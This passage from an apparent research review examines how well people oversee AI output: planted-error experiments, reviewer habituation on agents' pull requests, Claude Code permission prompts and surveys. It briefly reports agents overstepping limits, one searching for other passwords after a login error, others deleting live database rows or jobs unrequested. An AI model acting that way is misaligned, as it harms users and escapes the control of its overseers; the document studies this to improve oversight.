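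People's first judgements, made before they saw the AI's answer, stayed about equally accurate across the four blocks, so fatigue or harder recordings can't easily explain the fall in final accuracy. From the second block on, the first judgements were more accurate than the final ones, which means people changed some correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's answer.

This was more reasonable than it sounds, given what they had read. Suppose a doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The AI will be right in about 86 per cent of such disagreements, so the doctor should usually give way. But if the AI starts failing and no one reveals the correct answers, the disagreements will look to the doctor like their own mistakes. Schlicker and colleagues found some support for this. People lost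 confidence in their first judgements before they lost trust in the AI, even though those judgements had not become less accurate.

A default distrust rule might have helped here, because it would have contradicted the figure of 96 per cent. If the doctor had assumed that the AI was right only half the time, the same arithmetic would favour the doctor's own answer in 80 per cent of disagreements. But nobody has run the trial with that instruction, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* gives reason for caution. It describes an experiment with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors still reasoned significantly worse about their cases than those whose advice was sound. The course did not prevent the harm, and without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell whether it reduced it.

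The breakdown in the heart-sound trial also happened over only 40 recordings. In a hospital it might take months, which would probably make it harder to notice. But hospital doctors would also have chances to discover it that the trial's doctors lacked, such as examining the patient or consulting other tests.

### Starting level, decline and recovery

Catch rates vary widely across these experiments, but they can't be used to rank the groups of reviewers because the planted errors were too different.

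| Experiment | Share of items with a planted fault | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, testers | One command per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers | 33% silent, 33% visible | 39% of silent defects | Not reported |
| *EduPanel*, teaching experts | 25% | 44% | 10% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | 100% | 58% | No sound items |
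| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |

Detection rates started low even where faults were common. Only the testers faced anything like the long run of correct output that a good AI system produces, and they did worst. The other rates in the table are probably higher than they would be in everyday work, where faults are rarer.

Reviewers missed errors for different reasons, which affect how much a distrust rule could help. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29 per cent of the smallest planted errors and 55 per cent of the largest, as one would expect of people who were reading and trying to judge. Most of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so many of them were probably not reading. A rule that got them to read could help a great deal. The programmers who reran the supplied example and said they were satisfied needed to know what to test, and they wouldn't learn that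 from an instruction to be suspicious.

Almost all the evidence that reviewers get worse over time comes from the testers. The programmers got better during their session, but two thirds of the agent's solutions were faulty and the researchers told the programmers their results halfway through. The heart-sound trial can't show whether reviewers get worse, because the AI changed during the session. It does show that the same level of checking can become inadequate when the system gets worse and nobody notices.

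A failure can make people more alert again only if they recognise it. The programmers' failed tests came with a comment explaining the fault, and even then the benefit was small and uncertain. Most of the doctors never realised that the AI was failing, so they had no reason to become more careful. The testers each met only one dangerous command, so we don't know whether someone who approved it and then learned what it was would have read the next prompt more carefully.

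## Field records of code review and permission prompts

Software projects log who reviewed each change, when, and with what result, so programming offers the longest records of people checking AI work. The records cover months of ordinary work instead of an hour in an experiment. But nobody planted errors to test the reviewers, and the logs rarely show which changes were faulty. Researchers must judge from approvals, comments and waiting times whether reviewers are getting careless or the AI is getting better.

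### How reviewers handle a pull request

A programmer or an AI agent proposes a change to a project by opening a pull request, which describes the change and shows every line it would add or remove. Automatic tests usually run first. A reviewer then reads the change, can comment on particular lines, and submits a review that approves it, requests changes or only comments. The author may revise the work and request another review, sometimes several times, before someone merges or closes the pull request.

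AI-written pull requests seem to get either extra discussion or none. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues found people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. It also reports that Duma and colleagues found many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that people who did get involved were often steering the agent rather than independently reviewing its work. These are averages over many people, so they can't show whether any one reviewer becomes less careful with practice.

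### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed individual reviewers using a public dataset of pull requests that AI coding agents had sent to GitHub projects between January and July 2025. They studied the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests, with 11,429 reviews between them. Half had done 17 reviews or fewer, and 52 had done at least 50.

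The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. Approvals rose from 30.1 per cent of reviews in the early half to 36.8 per cent in the late half. When they split the reviews into tenths instead, the difference between the first and last tenths was larger.

| Per review | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
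| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on particular lines | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The number of comments fell by 22 per cent while the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points. Only about 52 per cent of the reviewers became more approving; 28 per cent became less approving and the rest stayed the same.

The approval rate is a share of reviews rather than of pull requests, so a rate of 30 per cent is not necessarily strict. A reviewer who comments twice on each pull request before approving it has an approval rate of 33 per cent, and one who comments once has a rate of 50 per cent, although both eventually approve every pull request. Some of the rise could therefore have come from agents' changes needing fewer rounds of correction.

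The typical wait between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half. Yu and colleagues suggest that agents' work waited longer in the queue and then got a quicker review. The longer queue is plausible, but the data don't show whether reviews were quicker, because the recorded delay doesn't separate time spent waiting from time spent reviewing.

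### Better code or less care?

Yu and colleagues say three explanations fit these results. Reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more, they may have been overloaded, or they may have become habituated and started approving by reflex. The researchers favour habituation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect just as closely.

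That argument is weak, because a reviewer who is recalibrating also reads less carefully. If the code improved, comments would fall even among reviewers who read every line as carefully as before, because they would find fewer problems.

The rise in approvals could account for most of the fall in comments. If reviewers never commented on particular lines when they approved, all the comments would belong to the other reviews, which would have averaged 1.01 / 0.721, or 1.40 comments, in the first tenth and 0.79 / 0.576, or 1.37, in the last. Reviewers who still had objections would then have been writing almost as much as before. This assumption is too extreme, since people do sometimes approve a change and leave a remark. If approvals averaged 0.3 comments each, the average for the other reviews would have fallen by about 10 per cent, less than half of the headline decline.

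The reviewers whose approval rates barely changed wrote slightly more comments in the late half. So the records show no obvious group of reviewers who kept approving at the same rate while putting in less effort.

Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date, because improvements in the agents between January and July would also raise approval. For each of 343 reviewers, they predicted approval from the date and the number of agent reviews the person had already done. Approval rose with experience for 65 per cent of the reviewers, and the date seemed to add little. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, and most of these reviewers had done too few reviews to separate the two effects. Across the whole group, approval of agents' code rose from 30.7 per cent in January to 41.7 per cent in July, nearly as large an increase as the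 one with experience.

Even if experience does lead reviewers to approve more code, the reason may not be habituation. Many of these reviewers may have been giving the agents their tasks, as Duma's finding about steering suggests. Someone who has worked with an agent for three months knows which jobs it does badly and how to word a request. That person would get better code from the same AI model in month three than in month one, and would be right to approve more of it.

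For comparison, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human pull requests from the same projects, and 728 people had reviewed both kinds. The approval rate for human code fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, when it was about 10 percentage points lower than the rate for agents' code. This rules out the possibility that reviewers had become more lenient about all code. But either improvement in the agents or habituation to agents alone would produce the same pattern.

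Human code is also an unstable baseline for comparison. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 294 projects in which the merge rate for one-time contributors fell 18 per cent below its expected level as AI-generated contributions put more pressure on projects. If people submitted more poor AI code under their own names, the approval rate for "human" pull requests would fall even if reviewers had not changed.

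Results for individual agents are also inconclusive. Approval rose by 9.1 points for GitHub's Copilot and 3.8 for Cognition AI's Devin, though the rise for Devin could be due to chance. Codex and Cursor had too few repeat reviewers for a firm answer. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approval of Copilot, Codex and Devin rose by similar amounts (8.7 to 9.8 points). Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers changed rather than the code. However, all the agents received updates in 2025, and a person who learns to direct one agent well probably directs the next one better too.

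The size of the average pull request stayed flat, so agents weren't simply submitting easier, shorter changes. Size is a poor measure of quality, however, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure. Records of which approved changes later caused bugs or had to be undone would be far more useful. If approvals rose but later bugs didn't, reviewers were probably recalibrating, whereas a rise in bugs per approved change would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping.

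The study is good evidence that people approve agents' work more readily as they see more of it, but it offers little evidence of why. It also can't show whether a default distrust rule slows this change, because it didn't separate projects with such a rule from projects without one.

### Do habituated reviewers write emptier comments?

An inattentive reviewer might still leave comments, but vaguer ones. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked for this in 10,104 comments. The comments came from the same 400 people and 11,429 reviews, so the paper's finding that approval rose does not independently confirm the earlier result.

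The researchers measured how varied and how predictable the words in the comments were, how often comments mentioned specifics such as file names and line numbers, and whether they contained a question, a suggested action or code. None of these measures declined steadily with experience. About 73 per cent of comments asked or proposed something in the first tenth and 71 per cent in the last, and the average length stayed between 16 and 20 words. People wrote fewer comments, but those comments looked about as useful as before.

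This is some evidence against the habituation account, which the researchers had expected to confirm. A reviewer who had lapsed into approving by reflex would more plausibly write "looks good" than a specific remark about line 42. The evidence doesn't refute the account, since a reviewer can write two good comments on the first file and never open the other nine.

A subtler test did find that people's later comments differed from their earlier ones. It used software to turn each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the difference was larger than shuffling the comments at random would produce. But people changed in different directions, and the changes didn't add up to a general decline. People may just have moved on to different code, since comments written in the same month often concern the same files.

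A program that used these differences to guess whether a batch of five comments came from a reviewer's early or late period scored 0.74 on a standard measure of accuracy, while always guessing "late" scored 0.71. The paper suggests that companies could use the underlying measure to monitor reviewers for habituation. But it was trained to tell early comments from late ones, and nobody has shown that it can tell careless reviewers from careful ones. An employer who used it could reprimand reviewers whose comments had changed only because they changed projects.

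Approvals also tended to shift before the comments became more or less technical, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Reading the comments would therefore give little early warning of a change in approvals.

### Bigger changes, fewer comments per line

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes auditing how well developers understand their own work, and supports the proposal with data from a later period and many more projects. The data are pull requests from 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. The paper compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026.

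The researchers counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author or a bot had submitted a review within eight weeks. They recognised AI work by traces some tools leave, such as a note that Claude Code generated the change. By the second quarter of 2026, about 17 per cent of pull requests had such a trace. Other tools leave none, so the group without traces certainly includes some AI-written code. The researchers also set apart 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, a pace that suggests automation but doesn't prove that AI wrote the code.

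The columns for lines and comments per reviewed request in this table follow from the monthly totals they published.

| Merged pull requests | Reviewed by a person | Lines per reviewed request | Comments per 1,000 lines | Comments per reviewed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, early 2024 | 77% | 366 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| No trace of AI, June 2026 | 79% | 603 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Trace of AI, June 2026 | 71% | 772 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
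| High-volume accounts, early 2024 | 49% | 228 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| High-volume accounts, June 2026 | 20% | 732 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

People reviewed AI-marked changes less often than other changes, by about 8 percentage points in a typical month. The gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight each project based on its number of regular contributors instead of its number of pull requests. With that weighting, the two review rates in June 2026 were practically identical, at 78 per cent.

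An invented example shows how the gap can vanish. A project with 5 contributors merges 900 AI-written changes and reviews 65 per cent of them, while a project with 50 contributors merges 100 and reviews 80 per cent. The review rate is 66.5 per cent when counted by pull request and nearly 79 per cent when weighted by contributors. Both figures are correct, but the first shows how much AI code is merged without review, which matters to anyone who uses the software, and the second is closer to the rate in a typical contributor's project. Reviewers in general don't seem to let AI code through unchecked, but a smaller number of projects merge a great deal of it for each available reviewer.

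The review rate for AI-marked changes also held steady. It was 71 per cent in both October 2025 and June 2026, with ups and downs in between, even though the number of such changes merged each month grew from 863 to 9,697. Reviewers could still have paid less attention to AI code without lowering this rate, because one click on "approve" counts as a review.

Most of the drop among high-volume accounts, from 49 to 20 per cent, came from projects that were not active in every quarter, many of them newer to the data. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, the rate for these accounts was still 44 per cent in June 2026. So although the drop looks like the clearest case of weakening oversight, most of it was not caused by established projects lowering their standards.

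The combined monthly counts imply that people reviewed about 76 per cent of all merged changes in early 2024 and 68 per cent in June 2026. The number merged without any human review rose from about 4,000 a month to about 16,000, partly because the later data include more projects. The share of changes that people review can fall even if no reviewer becomes less careful, because more of the code may arrive through channels that already had little human review.

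Bodkin and colleagues put the most stress on the fall in comments per line, which they call suggestive of reduced attention. In June 2026 the rate was 36 per cent of the early 2024 level for AI-marked changes and 46 per cent for changes with no trace of AI. Much of that fall occurred because changes got longer. Reviewed changes with no trace of AI grew by about two thirds, while comments per reviewed change fell by only about a quarter. Among AI-marked changes, reviewers left 1.1 comments per reviewed change in both October 2025 and June 2026, while the average change grew from 492 lines to 772.

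Whether that is a problem depends on what the extra lines contain. The count includes automatically generated files, which nobody would read line by line. Programs that review code may also have taken over the routine style comments that people used to make. But if the extra lines are ordinary code, reviewers are writing about the same amount of commentary on 50% more code, and a fault in any given line is less likely to get a comment. A rule that every change needs a reviewer wouldn't prevent this, because all of these changes had one.

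### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Programmers who use an AI agent also make much smaller decisions many times a day when they answer its permission prompts. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of these prompts at first and 97 per cent by August 2026. The company published nothing that would show whether users had become more careless, the commands had improved, or the mix of users and tasks had changed.

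The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting a whole task, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans but approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

The contrast between how people respond to commands and to plans shows that they haven't simply got used to agreeing with the machine. Someone who approves 97 commands out of 100 may have rejected two plans the same day. The contrast is weaker evidence about how well they check either one. A user can reject a plan that has nothing wrong with it because they would rather do the job another way, while a command to list the files in a folder offers no such choice. The experiment in which testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they were shown is a stronger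 reason to suspect that people approve by reflex.

It still makes sense to focus attention on plans. A plan sets out several steps in plain language while the user is deciding what they want, whereas a permission prompt interrupts other work to get approval for one line of code. But the worst surprises aren't in the plan. Anthropic describes an agent that was told to cancel a user's job, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. It also describes another that hit a login error and began searching for other passwords it could use. Nobody could have rejected those steps in advance, so approving plans carefully can't fully replace checking actions.

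Many users have stopped the prompts from appearing. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that let it run certain commands without asking. This share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some rules were narrow, but many allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. About 62 per cent of users had at some point told the tool not to ask again about shell commands or had switched its checks off, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

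A standing rule can be a good use of a reviewer's time. Someone who has approved the same test command 200 times learns nothing from the 201st prompt, and permanently allowing that command leaves more attention for unusual ones. But a rule that allows every Python program also covers commands the user has never seen, and that single decision applies to every Python program the agent runs for months.

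These settings also undermine permission prompts as a way of treating AI output as untrusted, because users can turn the prompts off, and the annoyance of answering them gives users a reason to. According to Anthropic, prompt fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto, a payroll software company, towards bypassing the checks altogether. The approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see, and the people who found prompts most tiresome are the most likely to have turned them off.

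### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic offers some evidence about what went wrong, which is more useful than any of these rates. In May and June 2026 it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions where people approved actions by hand and in 2.4 per cent of those where an automated check decided.

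This is the only field record here that measures bad outcomes instead of reviewers' behaviour, and its result agrees with the company's experiment. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and that could explain the whole gap. Suppose 24 sessions of each kind contained serious harm. If the safety systems had flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automated ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent. Sessions under the automated check tend to run longer without interruption, so they may contain more for a safety system to flag. The bias could equally run the other way, and it is impossible to tell without the total number of sessions in each mode.

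Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. People who keep approving by hand may do so because they work on live systems, where a mistake does more damage.

Anthropic was more cautious when it first described the automated check. It tested the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check let through 17 per cent of them. The company wrote that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who had been approving every action carefully. Some of the 52 cases were on record only because an employee had refused the action, so people at work do catch some of these actions, though nobody knows how many they miss.

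### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users let it run without manual approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with around 750 sessions. New users interrupted Claude in about 5 per cent of turns, a turn being one stretch of work between the user's messages, and experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. If people were only getting lazier with experience, they should interrupt less as well.

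Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubles but more than nine turns in ten still run without interruption.

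Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 per cent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped it because they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. The corrections show that at least some people are following the work. But stopping something dangerous was not among the common reasons, so a higher interruption rate is not evidence that users catch a larger share of dangerous actions.

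Users also have more to interrupt when an agent runs without asking. With prompts turned off, they can correct it only by interrupting, so some of the increase in interruptions may be corrections they would previously have made by refusing a prompt.

These figures also do not track the same people as they learn. The data cover users who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. These users may have been comfortable with automation from the start. Those who disliked automation or had a bad experience may have stopped using the tool before they counted as experienced.

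Anthropic's internal records come a little closer to showing recalibration. The company reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People checked less as the tool measurably improved, which is what they should do. However, work that succeeds at its task can still have hidden faults, and people who intervene less may also be quicker to call a task a success.

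Whether users are right to move from approving actions to watching the agent depends on how fast the damage happens. A user can stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong part of a program after five minutes and lose little, but a command that deletes a database finishes before anyone can interrupt it. In the company's sample of nearly a million actions by its business customers' agents, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, so asking about every action uses most of the user's attention on actions that could be undone. Watching and interrupting looks like a better use of time for those actions, but it is much worse for the few irreversible ones, and experienced users who turn off all their prompts lose the prompts for both kinds.

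In the same sample, people had some part in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds, and that experienced users probably take on harder work. Both are good explanations, but people are still least involved in the tasks where a reviewer's judgement would be most valuable.

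### After a project adopts a rule

The people in these records were already supposed to be checking, so to learn what a rule adds, researchers would have to compare projects before and after they adopted one. Many projects could now be studied this way. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular repositories on GitHub. Most of these policies allowed AI help, 74 per cent required a person to be involved, and 51 per cent required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

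*Making AI Visible, Not Vanished* (2026), by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. According to Rahman and colleagues, its main result is that projects that adopted an explicit AI policy had more disclosure of AI use, richer discussion during review, and differences in code quality. The richer discussion is mildly encouraging, because one would expect the opposite if reviewers treated the policy as a formality.

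The link between AI policies and richer review discussion is still an association. Maintainers who write a policy probably care more about review than those who don't, and something else, such as a flood of poor submissions, may have prompted both the policy and the closer discussion of AI code. More disclosure would also change which pull requests people recognise as AI work, making it harder to compare similar pull requests. Richer discussion soon after a policy arrives would also be consistent with either a lasting effect or a temporary one.

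Projects also revise their policies over time. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) classifies 281 policies and finds that maintainers later tighten quality controls, make people more clearly accountable, and extend the rules to AI-written reviews. Some maintainers evidently worry that reviewers may also hand their work to AI. These revisions make it difficult to attribute any change in behaviour to the original rule, though they also show that some projects notice when a rule isn't working.

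The classified policies are public, so researchers could match them with review records like those Yu and colleagues used. They could then check whether, after a project adopted a rule, its reviewers approved fewer changes that later needed repair.

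## Surveys and professions with a duty to check

Review logs record what people did but not why, so it's hard to tell from them whether a reviewer has grown careless or has good reason to relax. In surveys, people at least report what they think and do. Law and medicine offer another kind of evidence, because lawyers and doctors were accountable for what they signed long before generative AI existed.

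### Stated distrust and actual checking

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large annual survey. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people took part over seven weeks, and that 73 per cent of those who use AI coding assistants or agents use them daily. The question about how far respondents trust AI output at work received 14,304 answers (Stack Overflow, 2026).

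| When respondents trust AI output | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust to get 87 per cent, and calls this a huge increase from 31 per cent a year earlier. Most of that increase probably comes from a change in the answer options. ADTmag (2026) reports that 46 per cent of developers in the 2025 survey distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33 per cent trusted it. Someone who trusts only what they have verified could have chosen either trust or distrust in 2025, but counts as trusting in 2026.

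The most popular answer in 2026 covers only output that is easy to verify, though it sounds like a default distrust rule that programmers have adopted for themselves. People who trust such output may not verify it. The survey's one indirect sign of checking is that about 16 per cent of respondents said they visit Stack Overflow more often to check the sources behind AI answers. That share was smaller than the year before, but the fall doesn't mean much because this is only one way to check an answer.

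In October 2025 Sonar, a company that sells software for finding faults in code, surveyed 1,149 people about both whether they trusted AI-generated code and whether they checked it. All of them wrote code or managed people who did, and had used AI at work in the past year. According to Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 96 per cent don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always check it before committing it (saving it to the project's record).

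These two figures exaggerate the contrast. Participants rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale. The 96 per cent includes everyone who did not completely agree that they trust the code, even those who somewhat agreed, while the 48 per cent includes only those who completely agreed that they always check it. Another 27 per cent somewhat agreed that they always check, and 14 per cent disagreed.

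About 52 per cent of the sample did not completely agree that they always check AI code, and only 4 per cent completely trusted it. So at least 48 per cent neither fully trusted the code nor firmly claimed to check it every time. Some of them may check everything except trivial changes, which could be sensible. Colleagues and automatic tests may also catch faults after the programmer commits the code.

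Sonar has a commercial interest in showing that people check too little. A chapter of its report presents its product SonarQube as the essential verification layer for AI code, and the company advertises that SonarQube users are 44 per cent less likely to have outages caused by AI code. This is a good reason to be wary of how Sonar frames its figures, but not to dismiss the survey answers.

The answers about effort may help explain the gap. Thirty-eight per cent said that reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, while 27 per cent said it takes less. Sixty-one per cent agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. People who believe this have a reason to check, but they expect each check to be slow. A rule that makes them more suspicious strengthens that reason but doesn't give them more time to check.

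### Why programmers say they skim

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (July 2026) collected programmers' own explanations from public writing for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They gathered 31,079 Reddit threads and 7,630 web articles, then used an AI model to discard those that weren't really about code review. They drew a random sample of 3,100 from the about 9,100 remaining documents written in 2025 and 2026.

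AI coders then attached short labels to passages in the sample, each with a word-for-word quotation that a person could check. One coder looked for ways AI might weaken review, another looked for ways AI might strengthen it, and a third took no side. About 2,700 of the documents yielded usable labels. The researchers used these labels to build a theory of 26 factors and 67 links between them, largely by hand.

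Volume is usually the first explanation programmers give. An agent can multiply the code each programmer produces, but reviewers still have the same number of hours. Some reviewers read less closely. One writer says of an engineer with 200 AI pull requests in a work cycle, "they're skimming, not reading". Others spend more of the day reviewing, tire of it and lose the motivation to do it well.

Reviewers are also less careful with clean, conventional code, and approve it faster, because it looks as if a competent person wrote it. A third cause is that reviewers may have no way to learn what the code was meant to do. They can ask a colleague to explain a confusing step, but if an agent wrote it, there may be nobody who ever had a reason for it. They must then guess what the code should do before judging whether it does it, and even a careful reviewer can guess wrong.

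Agarwal and colleagues propose that scepticism counteracts the effect of polished output, because people who expect faults read more closely and find more. They also propose that a review policy makes reviews deeper, partly by making people answerable for the result. Both ideas favour rules that treat AI output as untrusted by default. However, sending every change to a person also adds to the volume of review, which is the main reason people give for skimming. The theory allows for requiring human approval only for riskier changes, and predicts that this would shorten delays, whereas a blanket policy would lengthen them.

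Agarwal and colleagues present all this as a theory to test. Their sources are people who chose to write about AI in public, including companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of the posts. When a cause appears in hundreds of posts, belief in it is common among programmers, which is a good reason to study it but doesn't establish how much it matters.

Before collecting these opinions, the researchers examined public pull requests. They found that in mid-2025 people merged more than half of agents' pull requests without human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen close to the level for human pull requests, about 14 per cent. Yu and colleagues, however, had found individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over part of the same period. Both findings can be true, since a project can start reviewing every agent's change while each reviewer looks at it less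 closely.

The comparison also depends on who counts as a reviewer. The developer who had called on the agent was the only one to examine 40.1 per cent of agents' pull requests, and the corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5 per cent. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

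### What people can't report about themselves

None of these surveys or opinions can show what share of faults reviewers catch, because people can't report the faults they missed. Their reported confidence can't make up for this, because most of the programmers who missed a silent defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were confident in their work.

Surveys of trust in AI are a poor guide to how much people check its output, even when they find widespread distrust. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust, a state of mind, from over-reliance, a behavior such as accepting a wrong answer. People may rely on a system they don't much trust because they are short of time or want to reduce their workload. For example, a tired programmer who thinks an agent is careless can still approve its code.

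A distrust rule may also distort survey answers. If an employer requires staff to check everything, anyone who reports skipping checks is admitting to breaking the rule. Reported checking could then be highest where the rule is strictest, even if people there check no more than anyone else. Anonymity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since people also like to think of themselves as careful.

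Surveys could at least detect some changes over time if researchers asked the same people the same question every few months. But Sonar's figures come from a single month, and Stack Overflow changed its question.

### Lawyers and invented cases

American lawyers already work under something close to a default distrust rule. In 2024 the American Bar Association, the main professional body for US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing ethical duties to generative AI. According to the legal data company Vaquill, how much a lawyer must verify under the opinion depends on the AI tool and the task. Lawyers can therefore adjust how much they check, which a rule to treat all output as untrusted does not allow. The opinion also requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on how their firms may use AI.

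*Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (Supreme Court of Florida, 2026) requires anyone who signs a court document to represent that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The ABA Journal reports that this applies to people without a lawyer as well as to lawyers, and that a judge can respond to a violation with a reprimand, an order to pay legal fees or dismissal of the case. The rule replaces various local orders that required people to disclose or certify their use of AI.

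Florida's rule is much easier to enforce than an instruction to be suspicious, because it concerns the finished document and not the signer's state of mind. A judge can check in minutes whether a cited case exists, without deciding how carefully the lawyer read the draft.

Even so, invented cases keep reaching the courts. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about them. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, puts the total at 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December. But the quarterly count fell over the first three quarters of 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth.

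Part of the latest fall is probably due to delays in recording cases. Vaquill gives the total on 10 October as 2,184, so Charlotin added 150 cases over the next six weeks. Only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the 150 must be older. The most recent figures will probably rise as more old cases are found.

Most of the cases also don't involve a lawyer's duty to check. Vaquill downloaded the database on 12 October and found that people representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American cases and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

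The count in Charlotin's database depends on how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, how often the AI invents a case, how often the lawyer catches it, and how often a judge or opponent notices the ones that get through. The database records only the invented cases that lawyers missed and someone else noticed, so the count can't establish that lawyers are checking less every year. Charlotin explains on the database's web page that it doesn't track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

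An invented example shows how misleading the count can be. Suppose courts notice every fake case that reaches them.

| | First quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Drafts containing an invented case | 2,000 (2%) | 750 (0.5%) |
| Share of these that lawyers catch | 80% | 50% |
| Filings with an invented case that reach a court | 400 | 375 |

Here the count falls slightly even though lawyers have become much worse at catching fakes, because improvements in the AI more than offset the decline. The count could also have risen about tenfold in 2025 if lawyers used AI ten times as much and checked it just as carefully as before.

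Charlotin mainly credits the fall in 2026 to better AI models and tools, and tells Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". That may well be right, but we can't tell from the improvement whether lawyers are still checking.

An audit with a known denominator is more informative. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. Because the audit covered sound references as well as false ones, it could show that invented references had become more common, not just more often noticed. It also found that checks by journals and preprint sites, which host papers before formal publication, caught only a fraction of the invented references.

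Researchers could do the same with a random sample of court filings, but this would measure only the faults that remain in the filings. To find out whether lawyers were catching a smaller share of the faults, researchers would also need the AI drafts the lawyers started from.

### Doctors, alerts and drafted notes

Hospitals have much longer records of how people respond to repeated automated messages. When a doctor prescribes a drug or opens a patient's record, the software may warn of a dangerous combination or suggest an overdue test. Doctors dismiss many of these alerts. People usually blame alert fatigue, which can mean either that doctors have too much to deal with at once or that they become used to the alerts over time.

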